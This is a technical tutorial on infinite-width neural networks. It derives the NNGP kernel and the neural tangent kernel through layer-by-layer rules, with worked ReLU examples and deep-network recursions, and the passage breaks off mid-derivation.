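# Neural network kernels layer by layer: the NNGP kernel, the neural tangent kernel and the infinite-width limit

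## Background: random wide networks, Gaussian processes and kernels

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start at random values, and training changes them step by step until the function fits a set of examples. The random start makes both the initial function and the path of training hard to describe for a network of ordinary size, but much simpler to describe when the layers are very wide. In the limit of infinite width, the outputs of an untrained network follow a Gaussian process, a well-understood kind of random function, and training by gradient descent becomes regression with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, called a kernel. Two kernels, the neural network Gaussian process kernel (NNGP kernel) and the neural tangent kernel (NTK), are enough to describe the network before and during training, and for many architectures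 a single pass through the layers computes both.

The infinite-width limit allows exact statements about deep networks, which are otherwise rare. Its kernels can also be used for prediction in place of the network, and in some settings they predict as well or better (Bahri, Hanin and colleagues, 2023, *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*).

### Layers, width and random weights

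The simplest network is a stack of dense layers. Each unit in a dense layer takes all the values from the layer below, forms a weighted sum, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function φ:

z_i(x) = Σ_j W_ij a_j(x) + b_i,  a_i(x) = φ(z_i(x)).

Here x is the input, a_j(x) are the values from the layer below (for the first layer, the entries of x), z_i is the pre-activation of unit i and a_i is its activation. A common choice for the nonlinearity φ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, φ(z) = max(0, z). Without a nonlinearity, the whole network would be a single linear map. The last layer has no nonlinearity, so its pre-activations are the network's outputs. The width n of a layer is its number of units. Only the widths of the hidden layers, those between input and output, go to infinity.

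The usual way to initialize such a network is to draw all weights and biases independently from normal distributions with mean zero. Each weight W_ij has variance σ_w²/n, where n is the width of the layer below, and each bias has variance σ_b². A pre-activation contains a sum of n weighted terms, so without the factor 1/n its variance would grow with the width.

Most of the theory uses a slightly different bookkeeping, the NTK parameterization. It draws every weight ω_ij and bias β_i from the standard normal distribution N(0, 1) and puts the scale into the formula for the layer:

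z_i(x) = (σ_w/√n) Σ_j ω_ij a_j(x) + σ_b β_i.

The product σ_w ω_ij/√n has the same distribution as the old W_ij, so an untrained network is the same random function under either scheme, but the two train differently at the same learning rate. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to ω_ij is σ_w/√n times the derivative with respect to W_ij. A gradient step on ω_ij is therefore scaled by σ_w/√n, and its effect on the product σ_w ω_ij/√n is scaled by the same factor again. A learning rate η thus acts on the weights as a learning rate ησ_w²/n would in the usual scheme. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), who introduced the neural tangent kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, trained with a learning rate of 1.0 and compared the behaviour to that of a classical network of width 100 with a rate of 0.01, as the conversion predicts. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural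 Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, stated more generally that the two schemes give identical predictions and training dynamics up to a width-dependent factor in the learning rate of each weight matrix. In the NTK version, one learning rate suits every width, so the infinite-width limit makes sense without further adjustment. Other ways of scaling the layers lead to other limits, some of which behave very differently in training.

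To simplify calculations by hand, all the worked examples fix σ_w = 1, drop the biases, scale the inputs so that the first layer's kernel is the inner product x·x′, and use φ(z) = √2·max(0, z). The factor √2 compensates for the half of the values that the ReLU sets to zero, so the average of φ(z)² equals the average of z² and signals neither grow nor fade from layer to layer.

### Kernels and Gaussian processes

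A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. For any finite set of inputs, the matrix of pairwise values must be symmetric and positive semi-definite, which means that Σ c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j), summed over all pairs, is at least zero for any real numbers c_i. The inner product x·x′ is a kernel because this sum is the squared length of the vector Σ c_i x_i. The same argument applies to the inner product of any list of features computed from the inputs, even an infinitely long one.

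A Gaussian process is a random function f whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. It is completely determined by its mean, which is zero everywhere below, and its covariance k(x, x′) = E[f(x)f(x′)], which is always a kernel. For example, let f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for points x in the plane, where w₁ and w₂ are independent standard normal variables. Then f is a Gaussian process with kernel x·x′. The points p = (1, 0) and q = (1/2, √3/2) lie at distance one from the origin and 60 degrees apart, so k(p, p) = k(q, q) = 1 and k(p, q) = 1/2. Before any values are observed, f(p) and f(q) therefore each have variance 1, and their correlation is 1/2.

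Regression with a Gaussian process starts from such a random function as the prior belief and conditions it on data. Let X be the list of m training inputs, y the vector of their targets, and σ_ε² the variance of the noise in the targets. The prediction at a new input x is again Gaussian, with mean and variance

μ(x) = k(x, X) [k(X, X) + σ_ε² I]⁻¹ y,

s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) [k(X, X) + σ_ε² I]⁻¹ k(X, x),

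where k(X, X) is the m × m matrix of kernel values between training inputs and k(x, X) the row of values between x and each of them. Suppose that f(p) = 2 is the only observation, free of noise. At q the formulas give a mean of 1/2 · 2 = 1 and a variance of 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. One can check this directly: f(p) = w₁, so w₁ must be 2, and f(q) = 1 + (√3/2)w₂ with w₂ still unknown. Noise of variance 1 in the observation would pull the mean back to 1/2 and leave a variance of 7/8.

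The mean is a weighted sum of the kernel values k(x, x_i), with weights that depend only on the training data. With zero noise it passes exactly through every target, provided that k(X, X) has an inverse, and k(x, X)k(X, X)⁻¹y is then plain kernel regression. The variance does not involve the targets at all. Bahri and colleagues also give the probability that the prior assigns to the observed targets, the marginal likelihood. With M = k(X, X) + σ_ε² I,

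log p(y) = −½ yᵀM⁻¹y − ½ log det M − (m/2) log 2π.

The first term rewards a good fit and the second penalizes an overly flexible kernel, so researchers can use the sum to choose between kernels without a separate validation set.

The drawback is the size of the matrix, because solving the equations exactly takes time proportional to m³, where m is the number of training examples. With a dense last layer, the network's outputs are independent and share one kernel, so a classification task with ten classes needs only a single matrix with one row per training example. Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2019) work this out in *Neural Tangents*, which describes a software library for infinitely wide networks. Their example is CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, for which the naive matrix, with a row for every pair of image and class, would measure 500,000 by 500,000.

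### Two facts about many random terms

Two theorems of elementary probability connect networks to Gaussian processes. By the central limit theorem, if n independent random terms have the same distribution, with mean zero and finite variance, their sum divided by √n approaches a Gaussian as n grows. By the law of large numbers, the average of n independent terms with the same distribution approaches a constant, the mean of one term.

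The pre-activation z_i(x) in a dense layer is a sum of n random terms divided by √n, so by the central limit theorem its values on any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian as n grows. If the weights are Gaussian, this holds exactly at every width, given the activations in the layer below. The covariance, σ_b² + σ_w² · (1/n) Σ_j a_j(x)a_j(x′), is still random because it depends on the activations that the lower layers produce. The average over n units converges to a constant by the law of large numbers.

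In the convention above, the squared activation of a first-layer unit has mean 1 and variance 5 for an input of length one. The standard deviation of its average is about 0.22 over 100 units and about 0.02 over 10,000. Such fluctuations shrink with the width n like 1/√n.

Two units in the same layer receive the same activations, but their covariance is zero because their weights are independent. In the infinite-width limit the units are jointly Gaussian, so zero covariance implies independence. The units of each layer are therefore independent copies of one Gaussian process, and the same argument applies to the next layer.

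### The two kernels of a network

The NNGP kernel K is the covariance of one unit's values on two inputs, over the random draw of the weights, in the limit of infinite width:

K(x, x′) = E[z_i(x) z_i(x′)].

The neural tangent kernel Θ is the inner product of two gradients:

Θ(x, x′) = E[Σ_p ∂z_i(x)/∂θ_p · ∂z_i(x′)/∂θ_p],

where θ_p runs over all weights and biases that feed into the unit, in its own layer and in those below. Neither depends on which unit i one picks. Both definitions work at every layer, and for activations as well as pre-activations; at the output, they describe the network as a whole. The same quantities measured on one finite network, without the expectation, are its empirical kernels, which vary from one random draw to the next.

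K determines the distribution of the untrained network's outputs, and the tangent kernel Θ determines the course of training by gradient descent. Θ has this role because it measures how much a correction at one input changes the output at another. For small ε, adding ε times the gradient of the output at x′ to the weights changes the output at x by about εΘ(x, x′).

In a finite network, the gradients, and therefore the empirical tangent kernel, change as the weights move. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the infinite-width limit this kernel is deterministic at initialization and stays constant throughout training. With a squared-error loss, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps) therefore converges to kernel regression with Θ, plus a term that depends on the initial outputs and averages to zero over random initializations. A network whose tangent kernel barely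 changes trains in the lazy regime. The opposite is feature learning, in which the hidden layers' representations of the data change by an amount that does not vanish with width. Reviewing the field in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) call the fixed-kernel theory elegant but conceptually limited because it does not capture feature learning.

### A short history

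In 1994 Radford Neal showed that a random network with one hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units grows, and suggested that something similar might hold for deeper networks. He did not supply the covariance function needed to compute with this limit. In 1997 Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, derived it for two kinds of hidden unit, one S-shaped and one Gaussian, and noted that, paradoxically, an infinite network may be easier to compute with than a finite one. In 2009 Cho and Saul, in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, derived closely related formulas while looking for kernels that would let support vector machines, a standard kernel classifier, imitate networks of ReLU and similar units. They imitated depth by applying the same formula repeatedly. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) and concurrent work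 by Alexander Matthews and colleagues then connected such kernels to Bayesian prediction with deep networks. Both papers appeared at the same conference in 2018. All of this work concerned networks with random weights, or Bayesian inference over them. Later in 2018 Jacot and colleagues introduced the neural tangent kernel and used it to describe training by gradient descent.

### Each layer as an operation on two kernels

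Researchers used to derive the kernels of each new architecture by hand, which Novak and colleagues describe as slow and prone to error. Their library treats a network as a chain of simple operations, each with a counterpart, which they call a translation rule, that acts on the pair (K, Θ). One starts with the inputs, for which K is the inner product x·x′ and Θ is zero because there are no weights yet, and applies the rules in the order of the network's layers.

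The rule for a nonlinearity φ uses two Gaussian averages. Let u and v be jointly Gaussian with mean zero and the covariance that K assigns to the two inputs. Define T(K) = E[φ(u)φ(v)] and Ṫ(K) = E[φ′(u)φ′(v)], where φ′ is the slope of φ. The two basic rules are as follows.

| Operation | New K | New Θ |
|---|---|---|
| Dense layer | σ_w²K + σ_b² | σ_w²K + σ_b² + σ_w²Θ |
| Nonlinearity φ | T(K) | Ṫ(K) · Θ |

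A nonlinearity has no weights, so it adds no new term to Θ and only multiplies each gradient by its slope. After a dense layer, the new Θ is the sum of two terms. The layer's own weights and biases contribute σ_w²K + σ_b², because the derivative with respect to a weight is, up to scale, the activation that the weight multiplies. The weights and biases of earlier layers contribute σ_w²Θ, where Θ is the kernel before the dense layer.

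Consider a network without nonlinearities or biases, with σ_w = 1, and the same points p and q as before. The first dense layer sends the pair (K, Θ) from (1/2, 0) to (1/2, 1/2), the second gives (1/2, 1) and the third (1/2, 3/2). After L layers, Θ is L times K. This constant factor cancels in k(x, X)k(X, X)⁻¹y, so the two kernels give the same predictions. Nonlinearities make the predictions differ because they change K and Θ by different averages.

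T and Ṫ require Gaussian inputs, so a dense or convolutional layer must come before each nonlinearity, and the library raises an error if it does not. In most cases, the simple layer-by-layer scheme also requires that different layers do not share weights. The two averages have closed formulas for only a small set of nonlinearities, including the ReLU, and need numerical evaluation for the others.

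## One hidden layer of ReLU units

The smallest network that combines weights with a nonlinearity has one hidden layer and a single output. In the convention for worked examples it computes

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ_j v_j φ(w_j·x),  φ(z) = √2·max(0, z).

The sum runs over the n hidden units, w_j is the vector of weights from the input to unit j, and v_j is the weight from unit j to the output. All the weights are independent draws from N(0, 1). Both limiting kernels follow from this formula in a few lines.

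### The output before training

Each summand v_jφ(w_j·x) depends only on its own weights, so the n summands are independent and share one distribution. Their mean is zero because v_j has mean zero and is independent of w_j. For two inputs x and x′ the covariance of the outputs is

E[f(x)f(x′)] = (1/n) Σ_j Σ_k E[v_j v_k] E[φ(w_j·x)φ(w_k·x′)] = E[φ(w·x)φ(w·x′)].

The terms with j ≠ k vanish because E[v_j v_k] = 0, and the n remaining terms are equal. Bahri and colleagues do the same calculation with biases and general variances and get σ_b² + σ_w²E[φ(w·x)φ(w·x′)]. The numbers w·x and w·x′ are jointly Gaussian with covariance x·x′ for any input dimension, because the entries of w are Gaussian. The expectation is therefore the average T from the rule for nonlinearities, applied to the input kernel x·x′.

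This covariance is exact at every width, and the width affects only the shape of the distribution. For an input of length one, the fourth moment E[f(x)⁴] is 3 + 15/n, compared with 3 for a Gaussian of the same variance. It equals 18 for one hidden unit and 3.15 for a hundred. Since f(x) is a sum of n independent terms, it becomes Gaussian as n grows, by the central limit theorem. The same is true of any weighted sum of outputs Σ c_a f(x_a), so the outputs at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian in the limit.

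*An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks* (2022) states Neal's original theorem for a bounded nonlinearity and independent weights with mean zero and finite variance. The ReLU is unbounded, but the central limit theorem only needs each summand to have finite variance, which here is |x|². The output weights do not have to be Gaussian. If the first-layer weights are not Gaussian, the limit is still a Gaussian process, but w·x is in general no longer Gaussian, so T gives the wrong covariance.

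### The two averages for ReLU units

T and Ṫ depend on w only through its projection onto the plane that contains x and x′. This projection is a standard two-dimensional Gaussian vector, so its direction is uniform and its squared length r² has mean 2. Let x and x′ be unit vectors with angle θ between them, and let ρ = cos θ.

The slope φ′ is √2 for positive arguments and zero for negative ones, so φ′(w·x)φ′(w·x′) equals 2 when both inner products are positive and zero otherwise. The first product is positive for half of all directions of w, and so is the second. These two half-planes overlap in a wedge of angle π − θ, which is a fraction (π − θ)/2π of the full circle. Hence

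Ṫ = (π − θ)/π = (π − arccos ρ)/π.

T is an integral over the same wedge. If w makes the angle α with x, then w·x = r cos α and w·x′ = r cos(α − θ), and

T = 2 · (E[r²]/2π) ∫ cos α cos(α − θ) dα = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π = (√(1−ρ²) + (π − arccos ρ)ρ)/π,

where α runs from θ − π/2 to π/2. For inputs of other lengths T gains the factor |x||x′|, because φ(cz) = cφ(z) for positive c, while Ṫ stays the same.

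Cho and Saul call these functions the arc-cosine kernels of degree one and degree zero. They belong to a family with one member for each power of the ReLU, and the definition contains a factor of 2 that matches the √2 in φ. For the plain ReLU, both formulas are half as large. *Neural Tangent Kernel: A Survey* (Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov, 2022) derives this version by integrating over one Gaussian variable at a time. Cho and Saul point out that the degree-one kernel preserves length, since T(x, x) = |x|², and that it is zero for opposite inputs x and −x. It has no free parameter, unlike the Gaussian kernel exp(−A|x − x′|²), whose width A the user must choose.

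### The tangent kernel as two sums

The tangent kernel needs the derivatives of f with respect to every weight:

∂f(x)/∂v_j = φ(w_j·x)/√n,  ∂f(x)/∂w_j = v_j φ′(w_j·x) x/√n.

Multiplying the derivatives at x by those at x′ and adding over all weights gives the empirical kernel of the finite network,

Θ̂(x, x′) = (1/n) Σ_j φ(w_j·x)φ(w_j·x′) + (x·x′) (1/n) Σ_j v_j² φ′(w_j·x)φ′(w_j·x′).

The first sum comes from the output weights and the second from the first-layer weights. Both are averages of n independent terms, so the law of large numbers applies to each. The first average tends to T, which is the NNGP kernel K. In the second, v_j² is independent of w_j and has mean 1, so the average tends to Ṫ. In the limit

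Θ(x, x′) = K(x, x′) + (x·x′) Ṫ(x, x′).

The two sums come from training different layers. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes weakly trained networks, in which only the last layer learns, from fully trained ones. In a weakly trained wide network, gradient descent on the squared error amounts to kernel regression with K. Training the first layer as well adds the second sum to the kernel.

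The points p and q from the earlier examples are 60 degrees apart, so T = (0.866 + 2.094 · 0.5)/π = 0.609 and Ṫ = 2/3. This gives K(p, q) = 0.609 and Θ(p, q) = 0.609 + 0.5 · 0.667 = 0.942. An input paired with itself has K = 1 and Θ = 2. The formulas give the following values for other angles between inputs of length one.

| Angle | x·x′ | K | Ṫ | Θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.609 | 0.667 | 0.942 |
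| 90° | 0 | 0.318 | 0.5 | 0.318 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.109 | 0.333 | −0.058 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

K is never negative, because ReLU activations are never negative. The two kernels also give different similarities for p and q, whose cosine is 0.5. Relative to each kernel's value for an input with itself, K(p, q) is 0.609 and Θ(p, q) is 0.471. If f(p) = 2 is again the only observation, regression with K predicts 1.22 at q, with variance 0.63, and regression with Θ predicts 0.94, compared with 1 for the plain inner product.

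At finite width these numbers fluctuate. For p paired with itself, each hidden unit contributes a term with mean 2 and variance 12, so the empirical value has a standard deviation of 0.35 at width 100 and 0.035 at width 10,000. Arora and colleagues prove a bound for ReLU networks of any depth. For one hidden layer and inputs of length at most one, the error is below 2ε with probability 1 − δ once the width reaches the order of log(1/δ)/ε⁴. This bound is looser than necessary here. The variance falls like 1/n, so for a fixed δ a width of order 1/ε² is enough.

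The usual scheme moves the factor 1/√n into the random draw of the output weights. As Golikov and colleagues show, the derivative with respect to an output weight is then φ(w_j·x), and the first sum grows in proportion to the width. The second sum stays finite because the squared output weights are of order 1/n. If all weights share one learning rate, small enough for a very wide network to train stably, training changes the network's output almost entirely through the output weights, and the effective kernel is K instead of Θ.

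### The rules for a nonlinearity and a dense layer

The same two steps justify the translation rules at any layer. A nonlinearity multiplies the inner product of the gradients at x and x′ by the product of the slopes, φ′(z_i(x))φ′(z_i(x′)). The average of the result is Ṫ times Θ, as the rule requires, if the inner product before the nonlinearity is not random. This is exactly true in the first layer, because the gradient of w·x with respect to w is x. In later layers it is true in the infinite-width limit, where the inner product converges to a constant.

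For a set of inputs, K and Θ are matrices, and the rule multiplies Ṫ(K) and Θ entry by entry. For each pair of inputs, T depends on K(x, x), K(x, x′) and K(x′, x′), so we must keep track of the diagonal of K. For the ReLU, we set ρ = K(x, x′)/√(K(x, x)K(x′, x′)) and multiply the formula for T by √(K(x, x)K(x′, x′)).

Novak and colleagues derive the dense rule from the independence of the layer's new weights. The earlier weights affect a new unit through all n units of the layer below, so their contribution to the kernel contains products ω_ij ω_ik of the new weights. These products average to zero for j ≠ k and to one for j = k, which leaves σ_w²Θ.

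Applied in order, the rules reproduce the hand calculation.

| After | K(p, q) | Θ(p, q) | K(p, p) | Θ(p, p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dense layer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 0.609 | 0.333 | 1 | 1 |
| Dense layer | 0.609 | 0.942 | 1 | 2 |

A deeper network only repeats the last two rows.

### Other nonlinearities

The dense rule does not involve φ, so a different nonlinearity changes only T and Ṫ. *Fast Neural Kernel Embeddings for General Activations* (Han, Zandieh and colleagues, 2022) collects the known closed forms and adds new ones, including those for powers of the ReLU, the absolute value, sines, Gaussians, exponentials and polynomials.

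The leaky ReLU has slope 1 for positive arguments and slope A for negative ones, and its T and Ṫ follow from the ReLU formulas without a new integral. Its T is (1 − A)²/2 times the ReLU formula for T, plus A times the inner product. Its Ṫ is (1 − A)²/2 times the ReLU formula for Ṫ, plus A. The unit √2·sin(√(2A)z + π/4) gives the widely used Gaussian kernel exp(−A|x − x′|²), which is therefore also the NNGP kernel of a network with one hidden layer.

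The error function erf, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, has the averages

T = (2/π) arcsin(2K(x, x′)/√D),  Ṫ = (4/π)/√(D − 4K(x, x′)²),

with D = (1 + 2K(x, x))(1 + 2K(x′, x′)). For p and q, erf units give K = 0.216 and Θ = 0.441, against 0.465 and 1.034 for an input with itself. The ratios are 0.466 and 0.427, so under both kernels p and q are less alike than they were as inputs, whereas ReLU units raise their similarity under K.

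Ṫ is the derivative of T with respect to K(x, x′) when the diagonal entries stay fixed, as differentiating the ReLU or erf formula confirms. Han and colleagues prove this identity for a broad class of smooth nonlinearities and use it to obtain Ṫ by automatic differentiation, so a closed form for T is enough for both kernels. This provided the missing Ṫ for the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is common in language models. *Avoiding Kernel Fixed Points* (2020) had already given T for the GELU and for the ELU, which replaces the flat half of the ReLU with an exponential curve.

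The identity works even when the nonlinearity is unknown. Earlier researchers proposed the kernel |x||x′|exp(ρ − 1) directly, and nobody knows which nonlinearity produces it, but computing the tangent kernel requires only its derivative, exp(ρ − 1). Han and colleagues compared kernels on a subset of CIFAR-10 for a dense network with one hidden layer and for two convolutional networks. The exponential kernel did best for all three networks, ReLU-like units did well, and S-shaped units such as erf did poorly.

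Where no formula exists, a series can take its place. The Hermite polynomials 1, z, z² − 1 and so on are uncorrelated when z is a standard Gaussian. If φ has coefficients c_j in these polynomials, then for inputs of length one

T(ρ) = Σ_j c_j² j! ρ^j.

For the ReLU the series starts 1/π + ρ/2 + ρ²/(2π). At ρ = 1/2 these terms give 0.608, close to the exact 0.609. At ρ = 1 they give 0.977 instead of 1, and the error shrinks slowly as one adds terms because the ReLU has a kink. Han and colleagues bound the error of a series of degree q by a multiple of 1/√q for the ReLU. For a function with k well-behaved derivatives, the bound falls as q^(−(k−1)/2).

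Numerical integration can also give T. Lee and colleagues (2017) computed it on a fixed grid of variances and covariances and interpolated between the grid points. Han and colleagues use Gauss–Hermite quadrature, which replaces the Gaussian average with a weighted sum over q × q points. Its error falls exponentially with q for smooth functions such as sine and erf, but only as a power of q for the ReLU and the absolute value. On the CIFAR-10 subset, quadrature and closed forms gave nearly the same accuracy for the smooth nonlinearities.

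Sampling, the method that requires the least mathematics, draws m random vectors w and averages φ(w·x)φ(w·x′). This average is the empirical kernel of a network of width m, so its error falls only as 1/√m. Han and colleagues tested six nonlinearities on 1,000 random inputs and found the Hermite series more accurate than sampling for all of them. The library of Novak and colleagues can sample entire networks when an architecture has no analytic kernel, but a sampled kernel can be a poor substitute for the exact one. Arora and colleagues report that an approximation based on a finite network lowered accuracy by 5% on the simple task of telling aeroplanes from cars.

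### Smoothness of the nonlinearity and of the kernels

The smoothness of φ largely determines which functions the kernels can fit. *Beyond ReLU* (Holzmüller and Schölpple, 2026) studies nonlinearities that are smooth everywhere except possibly at zero, and defines their smoothness s as the lowest order of derivative that jumps there. A step function has s = 0 because the function itself jumps. The ReLU and the leaky ReLU have s = 1, the standard ELU has s = 2, and tanh and the GELU have s = ∞.

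Their theorem describes each kernel's function space, which consists of the sums Σ c_i k(x, x_i) and their limits. Regression with the kernel always returns a function from this space. For networks with biases, inputs on a d-dimensional unit sphere and finite s ≥ 1, the space is a Sobolev space. A Sobolev space of order t, which may be a fraction, contains roughly the functions whose derivatives up to order t have a finite mean square. The order is d/2 + s + 1/2 for the NNGP kernel and d/2 + s − 1/2 for the tangent kernel. For ReLU units (s = 1) and inputs on the ordinary sphere in three dimensions (d = 2), these orders are 5/2 and 3/2.

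The tangent kernel is one order rougher than the NNGP kernel because it contains the slope of φ. For ReLU, as the angle between two inputs of length one grows from zero to one degree, T falls from 1 to 0.99985 and Ṫ falls from 1 to 0.9944. For small angles, T falls with the square of the angle and Ṫ in direct proportion to it, so Θ has a sharp peak where the two inputs coincide. For the step function, Ṫ has no usable value because the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the network has an NNGP kernel but no tangent kernel.

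Infinitely smooth nonlinearities that are not polynomials give much smoother function spaces, contained in the Sobolev spaces of every order. With biases, these spaces still include all polynomials, so the kernels can approximate any continuous function on the sphere. With a polynomial nonlinearity of degree m, one hidden layer yields only polynomials of degree at most m.

The worked examples here use a network with one hidden layer and no biases, which is a special case. Holzmüller and Schölpple split φ into an even part, which is the same for z and −z, and an odd part, which changes sign, and show that each part shapes the function space separately. The odd part of the ReLU is linear, since φ(z) − φ(−z) = √2·z. The difference f(x) − f(−x) is therefore a linear function of x for any weights and any width.

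This makes some very small data sets impossible to fit. Take the six corners of a regular hexagon, p, q, q − p and their opposites, with targets that alternate between 1 and −1 around the circle. Linearity requires the difference f(x) − f(−x) at q to equal the sum of the differences at p and q − p. To match the targets, the difference would have to be −2 at q but 2 at both p and q − p, which sum to 4. The kernel values in the table of angles also show that the fit is impossible. The alternating sum around the hexagon is 1 − 0.609 + 0.109 − 0 + 0.109 − 0.609 = 0 for K, and it is also zero for Θ, so neither 6 × 6 kernel matrix has an inverse. Biases remove the restriction, and for the ReLU so does a second hidden layer.

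## A deep dense network

A dense network with L hidden layers alternates dense layers and nonlinearities, so its kernels come from applying the two rules in turn. Number the dense layers from 1 to L + 1, where layer L + 1 produces the output, and let K⁽ˡ⁾ and Θ⁽ˡ⁾ be the kernels of the pre-activations in layer l. The first layer has K⁽¹⁾ = Θ⁽¹⁾ = σ_w² x·x′ + σ_b². Each nonlinearity, together with the dense layer that follows it, then gives

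K⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = σ_w² T(K⁽ˡ⁾) + σ_b²,

K̇⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = σ_w² Ṫ(K⁽ˡ⁾),

Θ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = Θ⁽ˡ⁾ · K̇⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ + K⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾.

Jacot and colleagues proved these recursions for σ_w = 1, and *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2019) extended them to any σ_w. In the convention for worked examples, K⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = T(K⁽ˡ⁾) and K̇⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = Ṫ(K⁽ˡ⁾).

With one hidden layer, the inputs to the nonlinearity are exactly Gaussian and independent across units. At finite width, neither property holds in the second hidden layer, because all its units receive the same random activations from the first. A proof of the recursions has to show that both properties hold in the infinite-width limit.

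### Gaussian layers on top of random ones

Lee and colleagues gave a derivation that follows the randomness from layer to layer. Fix a finite set of inputs and leave out the biases. The activations of layer l enter the next layer only through the matrix

K̂⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x, x′) = (1/n) Σ_j φ(z_j⁽ˡ⁾(x)) φ(z_j⁽ˡ⁾(x′)).

Given this matrix, the pre-activations of layer l + 1 are exactly Gaussian with covariance K̂⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ and independent across units, at any width. The lower layers affect their distribution only through this matrix.

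The forward pass is therefore a chain of random matrices, each depending only on the one before. Given K̂⁽ˡ⁾, the n units of layer l are independent draws from one Gaussian, so K̂⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ is an average of n independent terms. Its mean is T(K̂⁽ˡ⁾), and its variance shrinks like 1/n. As the layers widen, each random step converges to the fixed map T, and the chain becomes L applications of T to K⁽¹⁾. In this limit the output is Gaussian with the nonrandom covariance K⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾.

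At finite width the output is a mixture of Gaussians, one for each value that the random covariance can take. For a single input x of length one and ReLU units, the size of this effect has an exact formula. Since φ(cz) = cφ(z) for positive c, each hidden layer multiplies K̂(x, x) by an independent average of n terms with mean 1 and variance 5. After L hidden layers of width n, the variance of K̂⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾(x, x) is therefore

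(1 + 5/n)ᴸ − 1.

With three hidden layers, the standard deviation of K̂ is 0.40 at width 100, 0.17 at width 500 and 0.04 at width 10,000. The fourth moment of the output is 3(1 + 5/n)ᴸ, which for L = 1 is 3 + 15/n, as found earlier. Two units in one layer share a random K̂, so their squares are correlated even though the units themselves are not. This correlation goes to zero as the variance of K̂ does.

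Non-Gaussian weights affect only the first application of T, as they do with one hidden layer. From the second layer on, each pre-activation is a sum over a wide layer and becomes Gaussian by the central limit theorem.

Jacot and colleagues proved the same result by induction on depth. They treated a network as a shallower network followed by a nonlinearity and one more random dense layer. Given the activations, the outputs are Gaussian, with a covariance that becomes constant in the limit. The outputs therefore have the same limiting Gaussian distribution without conditioning on the activations.

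### Splitting the weights

The tangent kernel recursion follows from splitting the weights into those of the last layer and those of all earlier layers. Take one unit of layer l + 1,

z(x) = (1/√n) Σ_j ω_j φ(z_j(x)),

where z_j are the pre-activations of layer l. As with one hidden layer, the last-layer weights contribute K̂⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x, x′), which tends to K⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾.

An earlier weight θ_p affects z through every unit of layer l, so the chain rule gives

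∂z(x)/∂θ_p = (1/√n) Σ_j ω_j φ′(z_j(x)) ∂z_j(x)/∂θ_p.

Multiplying by the same expression at x′ and adding over all earlier weights gives

(1/n) Σ_j Σ_k ω_j ω_k φ′(z_j(x)) φ′(z_k(x′)) Θ̂_jk(x, x′),

where Θ̂_jk is the inner product of the gradient of z_j at x and the gradient of z_k at x′. The induction hypothesis says that Θ̂_jk tends to Θ⁽ˡ⁾ for j = k and to zero otherwise. The terms that remain are (1/n) Σ_j ω_j² φ′(z_j(x)) φ′(z_j(x′)) Θ⁽ˡ⁾, and by the law of large numbers this average tends to K̇⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾Θ⁽ˡ⁾. Adding the contribution of the last layer completes the recursion.

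Jacot and colleagues send the widths of the lower layers to infinity first, so the terms with j ≠ k are already zero when n starts to grow. If all layers widen together, each Θ̂_jk with j ≠ k is of order 1/√n, and there are about n² of them. Their factors ω_jω_k have random signs, so the sum is of order √n, and after division by n it is of order 1/√n and still vanishes.

For the points p and q, 60 degrees apart, one hidden layer gave K = 0.609 and Θ = 0.942. The second hidden layer has T(0.609) = 0.684 and Ṫ(0.609) = 0.708, so

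Θ = 0.942 · 0.708 + 0.684 = 1.351.

The third has T(0.684) = 0.738 and Ṫ(0.684) = 0.740, so

Θ = 1.351 · 0.740 + 0.738 = 1.738.

For an input paired with itself, K stays at 1 and Ṫ is 1, so Θ grows by one per layer and equals 2, 3 and 4 for one, two and three hidden layers. If f(p) = 2 is the only observation, regression with K predicts 1.22, 1.37 and 1.48 at q for these depths, and regression with Θ predicts 0.94, 0.90 and 0.87. Adding layers therefore makes p and q more similar under K but less similar under Θ.

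### One term for each layer

Substituting the recursion into itself gives the tangent kernel as a sum with one term per dense layer:

Θ⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ = Σ_l K⁽ˡ⁾ · K̇⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ · K̇⁽ˡ⁺²⁾ ⋯ K̇⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾,  l = 1, …, L + 1.

The term for the last layer is K⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ alone. Arora and colleagues derived this form from the gradients. Let a be the vector of activations that enters layer l, and let b be the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the pre-activations of layer l. The derivative of the output with respect to the weight from unit j to unit i is b_i a_j, up to the factor 1/√n. The inner product of these gradients at x and x′ is therefore the product of a forward factor, built from a(x) and a(x′), and a backward factor, b(x)·b(x′). The forward factor tends to K⁽ˡ⁾, and the backward factor tends to the product of the K̇ of all later layers.

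The limit of the backward factor needs an extra argument. Backpropagation computes the vector b of one layer from that of the layer above:

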